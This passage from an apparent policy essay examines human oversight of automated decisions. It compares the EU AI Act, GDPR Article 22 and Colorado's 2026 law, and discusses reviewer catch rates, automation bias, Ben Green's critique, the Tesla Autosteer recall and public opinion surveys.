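If the catch rate is low, the company should first try to show people what they need to see, such as the old account number next to the new one. If that fails, it should replace the prompt with a delay, an automatic check or a phone call. It should not ask more often, since more prompts would probably lower the catch rate further. If an audit of 2,000 approved payments of one kind finds no errors, the company can offer to stop asking about that kind.

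The company should decide in advance which results would lead it to act. For example, it might promise to redesign any prompt that catches fewer than half of the planted errors. With 200 planted errors, the measured rate would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so 35 percent would clearly fail, while 48 percent would be too close to the threshold to judge without more testing.

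The company should repeat the tests whenever it switches to a new model or the developer revises its specification. A model that makes half as many mistakes may need fewer prompts, but people also have less reason to read the prompts that remain. OpenAI requires every scope to expire, which suggests another routine check. A customer's permission for the assistant to pay without asking could lapse after a year. The assistant could then show her what it paid, what went wrong and what her checks caught before she decides whether to renew. If the company asked her every week, she would click through the renewal like any other prompt.

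Complaints from outsiders are the easiest sign to miss, because a supplier who was paid late or not at all may not know that an AI was involved. Each payment notice should say that an AI assistant prepared it and explain how to reach a person at the company that makes the assistant. That company should investigate even a single report of money sent to the wrong account. Thousands of satisfied customers are not evidence against such a report, because none of them was waiting for the missing money.

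## Writing oversight into law

A supplier whose money went to the wrong account can complain to the invoice company but cannot make it answer. A legislature can require an answer, but a bad rule would impose the same mistake on every firm at once.

The invoice company chooses a default that customers can change, and it loses customers if it chooses badly. A regulator's rule binds even a firm that has studied the error rates and would rather not check the AI's work. Such rules often protect people who did not choose the software, such as a job applicant ranked by an employer's system. The applicant cannot change the settings and leaves no log that reveals a view about the software. Regulators therefore have to rely on what people say they want, evidence of harm, and tests of whether a safeguard works.

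Laws are also slow to correct, because legislators have to agree again and companies have by then built products around the old rule. The European Union and Colorado both revised their AI laws in 2026, but they did so before the main duties had taken effect. That was easier than changing them later, but neither could learn from experience with the original rules.

### The EU AI Act: people who are able to step in

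The EU AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring and policing. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight. The provider, which builds the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
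- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

The article does not require a person to approve each decision, except when software identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. In that case, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

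The separation matters because two checkers who each independently catch 60 percent of false matches will together catch 84 percent. If the second checker sees that the first has approved a match and goes along with it, the pair catches little more than 60 percent.

The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether it is enough to require awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk directly. The programming experiment described earlier supports their doubt, because participants knew that the supplied tests were incomplete but failed to fix most of the hidden defects. A hiring manager could likewise explain automation bias perfectly and still follow the software's ranking every time.

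A regulator could demand more by relying on the word "effectively". The article sets no catch rate, but technical standards might. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the start of the high-risk duties from that August to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to draw on research about automation bias.

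These rules probably would not apply to the invoice assistant, because paying a firm's bills is not on the high-risk list. If the company added a feature that scored individual borrowers, that feature would be on the list.

### The GDPR: no decision by machine alone

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (Article 22, in its original 2016 wording). The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

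The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer who does nothing. European privacy regulators have tried to prevent this by advising that a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a bank can't avoid the rule just by having a clerk pass the score along.

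California's new rules on automated decisions raise the same problem. They cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a business falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. These criteria sensibly describe a good reviewer, but a company can easily write them into a job description, and finding out whether the reviewer does any analysis takes much more work.

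### Colorado: a review after the bad news

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it on May 14, 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops mandatory risk-management programs, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it.

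Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers tools that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits, with many exemptions. An organization that uses such a tool must tell people in advance. If the decision goes against someone, the organization has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the organization must offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

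The definition of that review is stricter than anything in Article 14. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". This last condition concerns what reviewers do, while Article 14 concerns what they are able to do. It is hard to enforce because someone who upholds 98 of 100 denials may have studied every file and found two mistakes, or may have opened only two files and upheld the rest unread. An investigator could tell which only by examining cases where the right answer is known.

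In October, Colorado's attorney general circulated a draft rule that presumes a tool materially influenced a decision about a person if the decision-maker reviewed the tool's output on them and reached a consistent result. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this confuses correlation with causation.

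Crenshaw's logic is right. Suppose a tool and a careful person each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in about 90 percent of cases even if the person never sees the tool's answer.

But the presumption determines only whether the law's duties apply, and an employer can rebut it with evidence of independent review, which only the employer can keep. Without the presumption, the state would have to prove what went on in a reviewer's mind. Crenshaw also warns that the rule removes the incentive to conduct human review, but an employer that wants to rebut the presumption has a reason to review independently and to record the review.

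Enforcement may be a bigger weakness than the definition. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix it first. EPIC, a privacy group, points out that individuals cannot sue companies that violate their rights under the law. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the work needs four-tenths of one full-time employee.

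| Law | What it secures | Preference or risk it appears to serve |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers who can understand, override and stop a system | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which the article names |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human on request, and limits on decisions without one | People's stated wish not to have a machine alone decide about them; the consent exception leaves room for those who don't mind |
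| Colorado's 2026 law | Notice, reasons, correction and review | The wish to know why and to contest it; the risk of wrong data |

The polls described earlier fit the middle row well, but they came after Article 22 and can't show that the human involvement it requires will improve decisions.

### Green's objection: a reviewer can make a bad system look safe

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argues that oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on reviewers to judge an algorithm's advice, but reviewers follow wrong advice and override good advice. The promise of a reviewer still lets an agency adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the reviewer gets the blame instead of the officials who bought the algorithm or the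 company that built it.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office is considering software that would wrongly deny 5 of every 100 applicants, and the office will accept no more than 2. It would reject the software if no one checked the decisions, but it assumes that a caseworker will catch 70 percent of the mistakes. That would leave 1.5 wrongful denials per 100, so the office buys the software. The caseworker actually catches 15 percent, and the office wrongly denies 425 of 10,000 applicants instead of the 150 it expected.

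A catch rate of 15 percent is plausible. Anthropic's paid testers did slightly worse, though they had less at stake than a caseworker does. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter similarly complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

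The objection depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the benefits office would have bought the software anyway, a caseworker who catches 15 percent of mistakes is better than none. If the office's current staff wrongly deny 8 applicants in 100, software with a weak reviewer would reduce that to 4.25, but a strict demand for proof might block the improvement. Green's test is therefore most useful if the agency has to compare the whole arrangement, including the reviewer, with the process it would replace.

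### What a reviewer is for besides catching errors

*Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, distinguishes three arguments for human oversight. The first is that people correct errors and bias, which Green disputes. The second is that oversight makes a person accountable where an AI system can't be legally liable. The third is that people can bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. The second and third arguments don't depend on people catching a large share of errors.

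A caseworker who screens every file looks for rare mistakes among hundreds of correct decisions. On appeal, the caseworker sees only disputed decisions, so boredom is less of a problem, and the applicant may bring evidence the software never had, such as a missing payslip.

But appeals help only the people who file them. If the office wrongly denies 425 people and a fifth of them appeal, even a perfect reviewer can help only 85.

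Dignity is another reason to require human oversight. A person who loses a home or a job can reasonably want someone to hear them out and explain the decision, even if the decision stays the same. Surveys are good evidence of this wish because the wish is about how others treat us, and measuring accuracy could not show it to be mistaken.

These arguments fail if the review is a pretense. In August, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published draft rules that include a sample notice telling a student that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". If the reviewer spent ten seconds on it, the notice gives false comfort and may discourage an appeal. The reviewer can also become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Holding reviewers responsible is fair only if their employer has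 given them the time, information and authority to say no.

So this defense supports a right to reasons, a right to appeal, and a named person who answers for the decision, but it doesn't justify telling the public that a system is safe because somebody looks at its output.

### The Autosteer recall

Regulators have dealt with the same problem in cars. Tesla's Autosteer keeps a car in its lane, but the driver must watch the road and is legally responsible for the car. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The recall notice said that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it.

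When NHTSA closed the investigation the following April, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard would have been visible for five seconds or more before impact. These drivers could take over at any moment by turning the wheel or braking, as a rule about the ability to intervene would require, but they lacked a reason to watch the road. NHTSA treated their inattention as something a carmaker should foresee and design for, even though the manual told them to pay attention.

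The remedy was a free software update. It made the warnings more prominent and Autosteer simpler to turn on and off. It also added checks that ran when drivers turned Autosteer on, used it away from highways or approached traffic lights. Drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive had the feature suspended.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes involving updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it, which weakens the protection for everyone else on the road.

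NHTSA soon counted 20 crashes in updated cars. That was a good reason to investigate, but without the distance driven, it doesn't show that the update failed. If the rate of such crashes with Autosteer fell from 40 per 100 million miles before the update to 20 after it, the update may have halved the risk. If the rate was 20 both before and after, the update probably did nothing.

The recall also specified features rather than a result. Tesla could install every promised warning without drivers watching the road any more than before. A limit on how long drivers look away, measured in a sample of updated cars, would have given both sides something to test. In the field trial described earlier, drivers became less attentive over weeks of use, so such a test would have to last longer than a day.

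### What the public supports

The most detailed international evidence on public attitudes to AI regulation comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States whether AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

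Respondents then compared pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices. Proposals for safety had a 12-point advantage over those for innovation. Preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

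The 12-point figure understates how strongly people favored safety when the two proposals had different aims. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so it could not affect the choice. When the aims differed, roughly 60 percent must have picked safety. A law based on that clear majority would still bind the other 40 percent.

Some countries also differed from the average. In China, the preference for safety was too small to rule out chance. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. For AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries had no clear preference between governments and firms.

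Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and the market, fits the public's preferences worst, including those of Americans. Their results favor that conclusion on safety, but they don't show what people think about human oversight, because no proposal in the study mentioned it. A legislator can cite the study to support regulating AI, but not to support requiring a person to approve its decisions.

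A deliberative poll in October 2025 addressed questions closer to those a legislature decides. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's 2024 act. They considered AI in workplaces, health care and housing, as well as consumers' rights and companies' legal responsibilities. The control groups had 273 and 67 people.

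The national sample is large enough to detect a substantial effect. The Colorado sample is of little use because chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 percentage points between its final answers and those of its control group. Colorado has also repealed the act that participants discussed, so their views are relevant to the current law only where it kept the same protections, such as telling people that an automated tool is involved.

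On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 chairmanship of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and disclosure of risks and incidents.

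International rules could meet resistance in some countries. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in the UK and four other countries preferred them, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. The term "human control" is as vague in a treaty as in a poll, so the independent checks may matter more than the principle, if they examine whether people actually exercise the control they have.

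### Three rules and what each assumes

A legislator who wants human oversight can write at least three different rules:

| Rule | What it assumes about people | Where it works best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human must approve | Reviewers study each case and are willing to refuse, even after hundreds of correct ones | Rare, serious decisions with time to examine the evidence | Reviewers approve without reading, and the record shows full compliance |
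| A human must be able to intervene | Somebody is watching, notices the problem and acts in time | Slow processes with visible errors and a safe way to stop | The stop button works, but nobody presses it |
| Oversight must meet a measured standard | People perform about as well in ordinary work as they do in the test | Repeated decisions where testers know the right answer | Companies test with easy errors, or reviewers improve only while someone is testing them |

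The EU's requirement that two people verify an identification is an example of the first rule, and most of Article 14 follows the second. Green's proposal comes closer to the third. None of the three laws sets such a standard, though one would make Colorado's ban on defaulting to the system's output easier to enforce.

A measured standard needs to track more than the share of errors reviewers catch, because a reviewer who reverses every recommendation catches them all. Suppose a lender's software recommends 1,000 rejections, of which 50 are wrong. A law could require reviewers to reverse at least 30 of the 50 and limit how many of the 950 sound rejections they reverse. An outside body should choose the test cases, since a lender could otherwise plant obvious errors.

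Such tests are expensive for a small firm, and for some decisions no one knows the right answer. Two honest judges can disagree about parole for the same prisoner, as the Virginia sentencing study suggests. For these decisions, a law can require tests of whether reviewers notice factual errors, such as another person's criminal record in the file, but it has to let reviewers judge how to weigh the facts, subject to appeal.

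The rules can also apply in sequence. A regulator could let a company start with human approval of every decision and collect test results for six months. The company could continue only if reviewers caught enough errors. Otherwise, it would have to change the safeguard or stop using the system, and adding a second person to approve decisions would not be enough.
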